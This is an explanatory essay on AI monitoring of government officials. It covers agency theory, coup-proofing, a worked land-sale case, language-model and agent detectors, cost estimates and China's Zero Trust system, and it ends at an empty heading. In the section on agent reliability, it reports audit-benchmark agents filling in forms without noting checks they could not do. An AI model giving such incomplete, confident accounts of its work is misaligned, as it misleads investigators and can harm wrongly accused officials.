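# AI monitoring of government officials and the entrenchment of political power

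## Why do rulers watch their own officials?

Rulers rely on tax collectors, judges, clerks, police officers and generals to carry out their decisions. These officials work mostly out of the ruler's sight and have purposes of their own. Governments have watched their staff for about as long as they have had any, and some now use software for part of this work: databases that link an official's bank records to land registries and company filings, programs that give people or payments a risk score, and language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that read documents and messages. The stated aim is usually to catch corruption. The fear is that monitoring will lead to entrenchment, which means making a ruler or ruling group harder to remove or restrain, by lawful means or any other. Both stem from a problem that economists and political scientists described long before such software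 existed.

### What a ruler cannot see

In the economics of delegation, a principal is the person or body that hands out tasks, such as a king, a minister, a party leadership or an elected parliament. Officials are everyone who works for the state, including soldiers and judges. Watching everything they do would be impossible or ruinously expensive, which creates two problems for the principal. Officials may behave badly once they have the job, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. They may also have had aims that the principal didn't know about when appointing them, which economists call hidden type or adverse selection. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, gives the textbook examples from insurance. Some people drive recklessly after buying cover (hidden action), and smokers are keener than others to buy health insurance (hidden type).

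For government, Magazinnik turns to a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in which bureaucrats are either slackers, who turn up for the pay, or zealots, who care about policy. Only zealots become experts, and only if the principal gives them some discretion to use their expertise for ends they care about. The principal can therefore have clerks who know little or experts with strong views of their own, but not neutral experts. If the model is right, very close supervision discourages officials from becoming experts, because it takes away the discretion that made expertise worth acquiring.

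Rulers often fail to screen out officials whose goals differ from their own, because people can hide their preferences. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) analyze a legislature that asks an expert to draft a policy. Delegation can leave the legislature worse off than before only if the expert prefers a policy that is bad for the legislature and the legislature knows too little to notice. Because screening cannot reliably prevent the first condition, rulers have to address the second by finding out what their officials are doing.

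A ruler who monitors officials may be looking for corruption, poor performance or disloyalty. These are different traits. An honest, hard-working general may be planning a coup, and a corrupt official may be devoted to the ruler who tolerates the theft. But much of the evidence for them overlaps. Suppose phone records show that a provincial police chief called the owner of a local mine forty times in a month. An auditor might suspect a bribe, a personnel manager might suspect that the chief is neglecting the job, and a nervous president might suspect that the chief is building a network of wealthy allies. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives the example of software that flags a change in a local official's spending or meeting schedule. A ruler who collects such records to look for one of these traits can also use them to look for the other two.

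### When is a bribe worth taking?

The standard account of deterrence fits on one line. Let b be what an official gains from a corrupt act, p the chance that the state catches the official, and S everything the official then loses: the job, the pension, the fine, the bribe itself. The official abstains when

p × S > b

If an official is offered a bribe of 10,000 and would lose 200,000 if caught, the bribe pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below 5%. Even a severe punishment may therefore fail to deter bribery if detection is unlikely.

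The reasoning goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which dealt with corruptible police and other enforcers. In the version taught in *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017), an official earns a wage w but would earn v elsewhere, and falls back to v if caught. The loss depends on how much better the job is than the alternative, so a government can deter bribery by raising pay as well as by monitoring more closely. If the official in the example stood to lose only 20,000, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter the bribe. With the loss fixed at 200,000, raising detection from 2% to 6% raises the smallest tempting bribe from 4,000 to 12,000. Deterring bribery is therefore a legitimate and strong reason for better monitoring.

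Monitoring has limits as a deterrent. Its effect depends on how likely officials think they are to be caught, which may be far from the true chance. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, reviewed the field studies and found robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that the effects of anti-corruption policies often shrink as officials find other ways to enrich themselves. A high chance of detection for one kind of theft may therefore do little to prevent other kinds.

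The formula also works less well when the offence is seizing power, because a plotter who succeeds gains control of the state and decides who gets punished. Rulers have therefore looked for other ways to handle subordinates who might replace them, starting with whom they appoint.

### Able subordinates and strong armies

Capable ministers and generals do their jobs better than weak ones, but they could also be more of a threat to the ruler. This is called the loyalty-competence trade-off. "Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gives it a mathematical form. Scott Gehlbach, who is working on a successor theory, calls the paper's model the first of the trade-off in autocracies. In the model, the vizier is the ruler's right hand, and competence means skill at judging the ruler's enemies. A competent vizier can tell how strong an enemy is and so can work out when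 betraying the ruler would be worthwhile. A less competent one cannot, and is therefore more loyal in expectation and cheaper to keep. The ruler still avoids completely incompetent viziers, because they waste resources on threats that do not exist. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

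The problem is most acute with soldiers. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A general who seizes power must also deal with the enemy the old ruler faced. McMahon and Slantchev think this is missing from the usual inference that a ruler facing a bigger enemy needs a bigger army and therefore runs a bigger risk of a coup.

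In a simple example using their model, personal rule is worth 1 and death or prison is worth 0. With the values they use for their graphs, a loyal general's stake in the existing order is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by 0.30. Each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined strength. If the general's force has strength 4 and the palace defences have strength 1, a coup succeeds four times in five.

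| Strength of the outside enemy | Chance that the general beats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

A general with a given army rebels when the enemy is weak but stays loyal when it is strong, because a state that may be about to fall is less worth seizing. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can set the army's budget so that the general never gains by rebelling. This fails when only the general knows the size of the threat. If the ruler arms the general for a large threat that turns out to be small, the general has both the means and the motive for a coup. On this account, the guardianship dilemma again arises because the official knows something the ruler cannot see.

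McMahon and Slantchev also dispute the loyalty-competence trade-off. They argue that competence costs the ruler nothing while weapons are expensive, so a sensible ruler would hire the best general available and limit the budget. They test this on Saddam Hussein, the usual example of a dictator who promoted cronies. Of the 27 people besides Saddam in the Iraqi high command in the last two years of the Iran-Iraq War, 19 held the same post or a higher one a couple of years later. Four left no trace in the sources, but even if Saddam purged all four, about three-quarters of those still living kept their positions. They call this evidence "only suggestive", which seems right. It covers one country over a few years, and eight years of war had shown Saddam which officers could fight. Rulers in peacetime seldom get such a clear test of competence, yet the model assumes they can observe it directly.

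Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also fail a ruler without staging a coup, by doing nothing to stop a popular uprising or a rebellion. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save the old regime. A ruler who wants to know whether the army will obey has to guess at a choice its officers may not have made yet.

### Coup-proofing

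Many rulers have taken measures to stop the army, the police or close associates from seizing power, a practice called coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) identifies five elements common to the practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The regimes put relatives and members of trusted ethnic or religious groups in the posts critical to a coup. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army. They set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and each other and reported to the leadership through separate channels. They also encouraged technical expertise in the regular military and funded all of these measures.

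Monitoring is on that list partly because rulers can run out of people they trust. Quinlivan illustrates this with Syria, where the ruling family came from the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had 13.7 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Keeping order by force during an internal conflict may take as many as 20 per 1,000, the level in Northern Ireland. An army large enough for foreign wars would be even harder to staff from one small community. A ruler in that position must arm people from outside the trusted group, and then wants someone to watch them.

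Coup-proofing seems to have helped Hafez al-Asad keep power in Syria. The country had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, the year he took over, and he still ruled when Quinlivan wrote. It also left him with an army that could not fight to its full potential. Powell (2017) cites several later studies which found that coup-proofing can reduce the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that sophisticated coup-proofing ended runs of repeated coups and gave rulers more time, but that the underlying risk stayed high. It is far from obvious what cheap software might add to this.

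### Watching before computers

Rival security agencies were one of several methods rulers used when all records were on paper. The most common was the use of informants, such as clerks or junior officers who reported on colleagues for money, for favour or out of fear. Communist armies added political commissars, who served alongside military commanders and answered to the party. In the early Red Army, a commander's order needed the commissar's signature as well. Imperial China moved its magistrates from county to county and barred them from serving in their home provinces, so that none stayed long enough in one place, or had enough relatives there, to build a following. Some rulers hired foreigners as guards. Gunitsky mentions the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors, whose members had no local faction to serve.

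All of these methods make the ruler depend for information on people who have their own interests. An informant can denounce a rival, or invent a plot because plots earn rewards. A commissar who shares a trench with a commander for two years may start covering for the commander. Security agencies compete for budgets and have reason to present their own enemies as the ruler's. A newly arrived magistrate benefits if the predecessor's books turn out to be a mess. The Praetorian Guard is the extreme case. It began as the Roman emperors' protection and, as Gunitsky recalls, was auctioning the empire by the second century.

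Ordinary law enforcement has a milder version of the same problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* considers enforcers whose pay depends on the number of offenders they detect. They lose income if they deter too much crime, so they may watch less intensively than the principal would like. Rulers who silence the press have fewer ways to check what their watchers tell them. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, note that a central government that censors heavily can come to depend for information on its regional bureaucrats or security services, which can use that dependence to advance their own agendas.

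Lupia and McCubbins write that relying on an informed third party is "itself an agency problem". They argue that a principal can still learn from someone with other interests if at least one of four conditions holds to a sufficient degree: the informant has visibly given something up to act, lying carries a penalty, the informant mostly wants what the principal wants, or someone can verify the story. Like a penalty for bribery, a penalty for lying deters only if it exceeds the gain. In their example, a penalty of 10 deters a lie that would bring the informant 8 but not one that would bring 13.

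### Patrols and alarms

A principal can also leave much of the monitoring to the people whom officials affect. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways in which the United States Congress monitors government agencies. In a "police patrol", members and their staff look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting offices and holding hearings. In a "fire alarm" system, citizens and interest groups raise complaints, helped by access to information and standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court. Patrols take a lot of time and money, and turn up much that no voter cares about. Alarms shift that work and expense to the people with a grievance, and legislators can take the credit for fixing the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore expected Congress to prefer alarms, and denied that a legislature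 that patrols little has given up control.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints about officials, works only if citizens dare to complain and courts or newspapers respond. A ruler who has frightened off all of these has to rely on patrols, which means inspecting officials' work directly. Until recently, a thorough patrol required many inspectors, each with the same weaknesses as any other informant. Software that searches records in bulk is a form of patrol, and much of its appeal to such a ruler is that it works without so many inspectors.

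Elected governments also want to monitor their officials, and for good reasons. Voters lose when a procurement officer takes kickbacks or an inspector never carries out inspections. But monitoring is difficult even with the best intentions. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, argues that bureaucrats are especially hard to monitor. Overseers inside an agency tend to share its bias against the public it serves, while outside overseers can make staff worry too much about being investigated.

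Democracies also monitor their officials, and the law often requires it. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, tells committees of Congress to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight* says the purposes of such oversight include detecting waste and illegal conduct, protecting civil liberties and preventing the executive from encroaching on the legislature. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) calls it an essential tool for making the separation of powers real. This kind of monitoring restrains the country's leader. Monitoring officials, even closely and with powerful software, is therefore not enough to show entrenchment. One would also need to know who receives the findings, whether officials can contest them,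 and whether anybody has the power to examine the ruler in the same way.

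## How does AI monitoring of officials work, and what does it cost?

A government that monitors its officials with software has to combine their records, pick out what looks wrong and decide what to do about it. These steps are much the same whatever it is looking for. In an invented example, Dana Kovic is deputy head of the land office in a port city and earns $30,000 a year. In March the city sells a plot of public land by the harbour for $400,000 to a company called Harbour Lane, and Kovic signs the papers.

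### One land sale, step by step

Different offices hold the records relevant to the sale. Payroll has Kovic's salary, the land registry has the deeds, the tax office has a valuation of the plot and the company register lists Harbour Lane's directors. The procurement office keeps the bids, the border police keep travel records and a government server stores Kovic's email. Each record looks ordinary on its own, so the first step is to join them, as the Chinese system Zero Trust did on a large scale. Records are matched by identity number where a common one exists, and otherwise by name and date of birth. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials could resist abuses of power partly because politicians could not observe them perfectly, and that AI tools are closing this gap in observation by merging and analysing records from separate systems.

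*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It lists the centralization of administrative data, and the use of that data for law enforcement and political punishment, among the features that enabled authoritarian practices. Such features were found in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. None of the six systems was designed to monitor government staff, but a state can repurpose a payroll database as easily as a welfare database.

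Once the records are combined, the simplest test is a list of fixed rules. One rule might flag any sale of public land for less than 60% of its tax valuation, and another might flag any sale to a company less than six months old. The harbour plot sale breaks both rules, because the city got 44% of the tax office's $900,000 valuation and Harbour Lane registered five weeks before the sale. Kovic's lawyer could read the rules and check whether the system applied them correctly. However, an official who learns about the 60% rule can avoid breaking it by selling at 61%.

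A search for unusual patterns works without a prior list of what corruption looks like. The software learns what ordinary records look like and measures how far a new one departs from them. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes algorithms that scan every transaction, not just a sample. One recent variety uses a language model. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied detectors for insider threats, meaning workers who misuse access that they legitimately have. The system writes out each day of a worker's activity as text, and the model predicts that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The anomaly score is

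s = average of −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of one half contributes 0.7, while a token with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9. If Kovic normally approves sales on weekday mornings, an approval at eleven on a Saturday night will push the score up.

A high score means only that the model predicted the record badly. Angdembay trained detectors on simulated office logs and found that scores partly reflected who the workers were, because some of the text described their posts and personalities. An official with an unusual job can therefore look suspicious on an ordinary day. With all the text counted, a day of misuse scored higher than a normal day for the same person about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting only the text about behaviour raised this to 85%.

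The system can also map family and business ties, linking two people whenever records show a connection such as a marriage, a shared address or seats on the same board. The brother of Kovic's spouse is a director of Harbour Lane. *Recurrent losers* (2026) applies a network method to bidding records from the Philippine public works department to look for cover bidding, in which a firm enters a bid it means to lose so that another firm's win looks competitive. Maps of family and business ties turn up coincidences as well as leads. If everyone has 20 relatives and business contacts, as many as 8,000 people can be within three steps of an official. In a mid-sized city, some of them will buy land whether or not the deputy head of the land office helps them.

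The system then combines these signals into a risk score, which triggers an alert when it passes a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70, and the low price is worth 30 points, the new company 15 and the family tie 25. A flat that Kovic's spouse bought in May for $210,000, without a mortgage, adds another 20, bringing the total to 90. Either someone chose these weights or software fitted them to past cases, in which case they reflect whom investigators caught before. A score of 90 makes Kovic a high priority for review, but it does not mean a 90% chance of guilt. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many people are flagged.

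An investigator opens the file. Guidance from the cybersecurity centre CERT, which Angdembay cites, separates spotting an anomaly from investigating whether it is real, and Kovic's case shows why. The investigator finds a soil survey in a paper folder that nobody has scanned. The plot is contaminated with old fuel oil and would cost about $450,000 to clean, which explains most of the discount. The spouse's mother died in January and left enough money for the flat. But the family tie is real, and Kovic never declared it.

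The last step is the sanction. The city has grounds to reprimand Kovic for hiding a conflict of interest, but it has no bribery case. If the process had stopped at the score, Kovic might well have lost the job. Sania and colleagues found that human checks can formally exist but do little, because the people using a system do not follow the procedures that make the checks meaningful.

### What language models and AI agents add

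Most of this doesn't need a language model, since governments could match databases, apply rules and draw network maps well before chatbots existed. Those methods work best on information already in tables, such as prices, dates and names. But much of the evidence about Kovic is in written text: an email to the valuer, the minutes of a committee, a complaint from a losing bidder. A keyword search for "bribe" will find little, because few people who take bribes use the word. A language model can find a message asking the valuer to leave the figure where it was last time, and connect it to a sale the message doesn't name.

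In Ecuador, where procurement takes up 24% of the state budget, the Kapak project at the Universidad San Francisco de Quito is developing indicators of corruption risk, and *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) describes a search for accusations in procurement texts. Earlier models for this kind of task found most of the genuine cases but also produced a great many false positives. Training better models is hard because researchers have few large, reliable collections of labelled cases.

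An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Given the alert on Kovic, an agent could look up Harbour Lane's directors, search the civil registry for their relatives, search Kovic's mail for the brother-in-law's name, compare the price with other harbour sales and draft a case file with a reference for each claim. A human investigator might need a week for this. Many such inquiries could also run at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, describes engineering projects that run for days and involve hundreds of subordinate agents. No agent working on the Kovic case would have found the soil survey, because it was on paper, so it matters whether the draft would have included a warning that something was missing.

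### How reliable are the agents?

Research on company audits gives some idea of how this monitoring might work and what it might cost. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the files of made-up companies, 179 files on average, and asked them to complete the spreadsheets in which junior auditors record their checks. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the reference answers. Eleven models attempted 45 tasks eight times each. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 69% of attempts, averaging $3.30 and 11 minutes per task. The auditors estimated that the tasks would take two to twelve hours each by hand. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost $0.14 per task and passed 33% of the time.

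Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks. If its failures were random, that figure would be about 5% (0.69 to the eighth power). The model must therefore be reliable on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others, so running it again and comparing the answers is a weak check. Review by a model helps more. Huang and colleagues also gave models completed spreadsheets to correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share that passed from 29% to 62%, which left more than a third with errors.

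The agents sometimes stopped at the most obvious document when a fuller one was available, or relied on records that the audited company had prepared when they could have used a bank statement. When necessary information was missing, they tended to fill in the form with whatever they had, without noting that they could not do the check. An audit reviewer can send the spreadsheet back, but in a disciplinary case like Kovic's, the same error could produce a confident report on an underpriced plot with no mention of the missing survey. Detecting fraud is harder than routine auditing. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which draws on real company filings and American enforcement cases, found that language models struggle to reason jointly about figures, managers' explanations and evidence of misconduct.

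Research on insider threats comes closer to the monitoring of officials. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days in a company and tested whether ten models could find the wrongdoers. Only 106 of the 2,904 records came from misconduct. The first stage picked out employees who deserved a closer look, and the second reviewed all the records on each one and gave a verdict. In one scenario, an employee tricked a colleague, Chris, over the phone and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models detected the trick, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared Chris because the strange login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris's normal work continued on the usual ones.

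Before any misconduct had begun, most models flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Flynt's test covers a single simulated company with three wrongdoers, and developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are weak evidence of how well such monitoring would work for a government today. The mistake about Chris is still a concern, because anyone who obtained Kovic's password could approve a crooked sale in Kovic's name.

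*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) improves on an earlier method in which language models classified raw computer logs directly. The earlier method caught every attack but raised too many false alarms for practical use. The new method got better results by having one model turn each stretch of activity into a list of risk indicators and a second model judge the sequence. But the tests used only the logs of people who had committed an offence, mostly from around the time of the offence. A government does not know in advance where to look, and nearly all the people it monitors will have done nothing wrong, so a larger share of its alarms would be false than in these tests.

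### The price of reading everything

Suppose a state has two million officials, each of whom writes about 7,500 words, or 10,000 tokens, on each of 250 working days.

2,000,000 × 10,000 × 250 = 5 trillion tokens a year

Having a model read all of this would cost $2.5 million at $0.50 per million tokens, or $25 million at $5 per million. Current list prices span a wider range. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives two rates for V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the parameters and a government can run it on its own machines. Yotta Labs (2026) gives the dollar price of the newer V4.1 Flash, also open-weight. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading closed model, is available only through Anthropic and its partners.

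| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading 5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.75 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $3.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $6.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40 million |

Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) reports that Claude models count about 30% more tokens for the same text, which would raise the last figure to $52 million. But monitoring can usually wait until night, and Solvimon puts Anthropic's discount for jobs that can wait at 50%, which would lower the figure to $26 million. The model also has to write about what it reads. 500 tokens of reasoning and notes on each official each day would add $10 million at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million tokens, or about $0.5 million at V4 Pro's off-peak rate of $1.98.

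Reading computer logs as well would cost far more. The simulated logs that Alghamdi and colleagues used contain about 80 million entries for 2,000 people, or 40,000 each. At that rate, two million officials would generate 80 billion entries. The method reads entries in overlapping groups of ten, so it processes nearly every entry ten times. If an entry takes 50 tokens, the total is 40 trillion tokens, which would cost $26 million with V4 Pro off-peak and $320 million with Claude Fable 5.2. Alghamdi and colleagues considered it impractical to run a language model on all of their own data. A government would more likely filter the logs with cheaper rules and statistics, then run the language model only on what remained.

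Paying people to read the officials' yearly output of 3.75 trillion words would cost $6.25 billion a year, compared with $3.3 million for V4 Pro. At 250 words a minute, the reading would take 250 million hours, which is full-time work for 125,000 people at $50,000 a year each. But a government would save less than this comparison suggests, because without a language model it would take samples, search for keywords or rely on informants rather than hire 125,000 people to read office email. For most states, the model's main effect would be to make a new kind of surveillance affordable, with little saving on existing methods.

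### How the Stasi compares

East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), is a better baseline than the hypothetical readers in the calculation above. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 189,000 unofficial informants, according to the German archive that keeps its files. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so there was one full-time employee for every 180 people, or one employee or informant for every 59. The 125,000 readers would outnumber the Stasi's full-time staff while watching only two million people.

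If a state watched two million officials as densely as the Stasi watched East Germans, it would need about 11,000 full-time staff and 23,000 informants. The staff alone would cost about $550 million a year at $50,000 each. That is more than ten times the cost of having Claude Fable 5.2 read everything the officials write, and about 170 times the cost with V4 Pro. The comparison is rough because the Stasi watched a whole population, and many of its staff did other work, such as spying abroad, checking passports at the border and guarding leaders.

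Staff and informants also did things that reading cannot replace. Informants could report what someone said in a kitchen or a barracks, and could ask a question to see how the person reacted. Reading email covers only what officials put in writing on systems the state controls, so it would miss Kovic and a brother-in-law settling the price of a plot over dinner. The Stasi comparison therefore gives a fair idea of how much cheaper it has become to watch what officials do at their desks, but a poor idea of the savings in finding out what they are planning.

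### Costs that fall little

Even if the models were free, a government would still need access to the data. The tax office may refuse to share its files, or the law may forbid it, and a company register is little help if Harbour Lane's owner uses a firm in another country to hide their ownership. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, most countries lack a systematic way to make their anti-fraud work coherent and well targeted. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, lists poor data, opaque algorithms and weak institutions among the obstacles to using AI against corruption. Cheaper models would not solve most of these problems.

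Somebody also has to clean the data. Registries spell the same name differently, list dead people as owners and confuse cousins who share a name. If a system attaches the wrong property or company to 0.5% of two million officials, 10,000 people will have somebody else's assets in their files. Language models can help reconcile spellings, but checking a doubtful match may still mean calling the registry or finding a paper deed.

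Proof is expensive because an accused official can contest it. U4 reports that in Britain, apparent shortcomings in an AI tool used by the Serious Fraud Office have led people to question past convictions on procedural grounds. Even the question of why the system flagged Kovic may have no stable answer. Angdembay tested explanations that point to particular patterns of activity inside a detector's neural network. The test compares the effect of removing those patterns with the effect of a control, a change that is as similar as possible but leaves the patterns in place. The result depends on how one measures similarity. Angdembay estimated that in 33 of 34 runs, moving that measure by at most 18% of the distance between two standard choices was enough to eliminate the difference between the two effects. A prosecutor who presented such an explanation in court would be relying on a technical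 choice that another expert could reasonably make differently. Proving the case from bank records and witnesses would be safer, but it takes investigators' time.

The state must replace the officials it dismisses, and their successors must learn the work. If Kovic is the only person in the office who understands the harbour's old boundaries, dismissing Kovic loses the city that knowledge as well as the money it spends on recruitment. False alarms cost money too, even when investigators clear the official quickly. If the state flags 1% of its two million officials, it has 20,000 people to investigate. Suspending them all on full pay for one month while it investigates would cost $50 million, assuming each earns Kovic's salary.

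Investigations would also cost more than the reading, at least with an open-weight model. No published figure covers such a programme, so this estimate uses assumptions that readers can change. Investigators cost $25 an hour, the same as the readers above. A first review takes 40 hours per person and clears nine in ten, leaving 2,000 people who need full investigations of 400 hours each. Half of those 2,000 lose their jobs, and recruiting and training each successor costs $25,000. The estimate also assumes that AI agents can cut the first review to 10 hours of human work per person by doing ten tasks of the kind Huang and colleagues tested, at $3.30 each. Agents save only a quarter of the time on full investigations, because people still have to interview witnesses, obtain documents and attend hearings.

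| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| First review of 20,000 people | $20 million | $5.7 million |
| Full investigation of 2,000 people | $20 million | $15 million |
| Replacing 1,000 people | $25 million | $25 million |
| Total | $65 million | $45.7 million |

On these assumptions, agents halve the number of investigators from 800 to 400 but reduce the total cost by only 30%. The estimated saving on first reviews may be too generous. Huang and colleagues found that agents documented too much of how they reached an answer and wrote in fragments, which made their work harder to check. If reviewing a draft took 20 hours instead of 10, the total cost with agents would rise to about $51 million. In either case, the reading costs $3.3 million with V4 Pro, a small part of the total.

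Much of the remaining cost is for checking whether alerts are right. A ruler who does not care whether they are right can dismiss officials based on their scores alone and save most of the money spent on investigators. Such a ruler could also have an AI agent write a file on every official, flagged or not. At ten tasks per file, two million files would cost $66 million with Claude Opus 5.5, or $2.8 million with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which failed two-thirds of its attempts at the audit tasks.

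## What has China built to watch its officials?

China is the best-documented national case of a government using software to monitor its own staff, although most of the documents come from the Communist Party and state media. They describe a long series of local experiments, which the party's leadership is now trying to join into one programme. Most of the software checks records against human-written rules, and the findings range from a party secretary's fuel bill to a rigged tender that led to a prison sentence.

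### Zero Trust

Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), a South China Morning Post report, described a system its researchers called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built with the party's internal control bodies. The software could cross-check more than 150 protected databases in central and local government, which it used to map officials' social ties. It looked for events such as a jump in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official's relative or friend. It then estimated the chance that the event was corrupt and sent an alert if the estimate passed a set threshold. Party investigators had spent many hours training it by tagging unusual entries by hand.

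The experiment covered 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, in fairly poor places far from the centres of power. One researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats. The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. If all 30 places used it throughout, that is 40 to 50 people a year in each. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Zhang Yi, a party inspector in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, said the aim was to "save" officials early in their corruption. In the deterrence formula, Zero Trust raised the chance of detection, but the penalty usually stayed small.

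Several local governments nevertheless switched it off, including Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan. An inspector in Xiushui county, where the system was still running, said no officials had been willing to hand over the data, though they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Some questioned its access to sensitive databases, since no law or regulation authorised a computer to enter them. The researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout.

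Counties may have dropped Zero Trust because it was too efficient, as the headline suggested, but the evidence is thin. The account rests largely on unnamed researchers, who had an obvious interest in blaming the resistance on guilty officials, and the local authorities did not answer requests for comment. Zhang is the only participant whom the South China Morning Post named, and he confirmed only that his office was under "enormous pressure" and was one of the few still using the system. False alarms or the lack of legal authority could also have led a county to drop it. One researcher conceded that the software was poor at explaining its conclusions, which would make any accusation hard to defend. The episode does suggest that a local government could refuse to be monitored, because the people able to turn the system off were among its targets.

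Xiong later wrote in *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, a promotional essay on Chinese anti-corruption technology, that the system had been suspended in "several provinces", but the original report named only three places, all in one province.

### Car logs in Guizhou, a "city brain" in Hangzhou

Guizhou, a province in the southwest, built narrower tools. China Daily's *Big data technology helps China's Guizhou fight corruption* (2018) describes an alert about a government vehicle that had travelled between the same two towns for 23 days in a row. A town's party secretary had been using it privately, and he or she received only a warning and a bill for 6,900 yuan (about $1,000) of fuel. Another alert concerned a county health bureau that had spent more than 150,000 yuan on office supplies. Its head had used some of the money to buy drinks.

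Guizhou also opened some of its data to the public, through the internet and more than 1,100 terminals at hospitals, service centres and village offices. A villager who checked his pension record at one terminal found that payments were still being made in the name of his mother, who had been dead for two years. A former village employee had been claiming the money. Such fire-alarm oversight, which relies on citizens to spot abuses, is rare among the systems that Chinese media describe.

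In the first half of 2018 the province collected 550 million records on welfare funds. The software flagged more than 275,000 of them as problematic, which led to the discovery of 6,934 violations and to 186 formal cases. That is about one violation for every 40 flagged records and one case for every 1,500. These ratios show how much sifting remained after the records were flagged, but they aren't a clean measure of false positives, because a single violation can produce many bad records.

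Officials may keep the same priorities even when they have better data. In 2016 Hangzhou, a wealthy eastern city, set up a "city brain", a platform that pools data from municipal departments for uses such as traffic control. For *Urban management in authoritarian China*, Tsai, Lin and Wang (2026) interviewed ten grassroots cadres (party and state officials) and three scholars about the platform between 2020 and 2022. They found that cadres used the data mostly for work that counted in their annual appraisals. Social stability was a "hard target", so disease control and policing each had a special team, while employment, school attendance, utilities and welfare shared one. Tsai, Lin and Wang conclude that officials' priorities won't change unless the appraisal does.

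The interviews took place during the pandemic, when disease control would have been a high priority for anyone, and Tsai, Lin and Wang don't claim that their findings hold for other cities. Still, the argument fits a case they cite from Zhengzhou, in Henan province. In June 2022 a bank there ran into trouble, and officials feared that customers would rush to withdraw their savings. The officials switched the customers' Covid health codes to red, which required the customers to stay at home. They used excellent data to protect themselves from a protest, but one broke out anyway.

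### The party's digital programme

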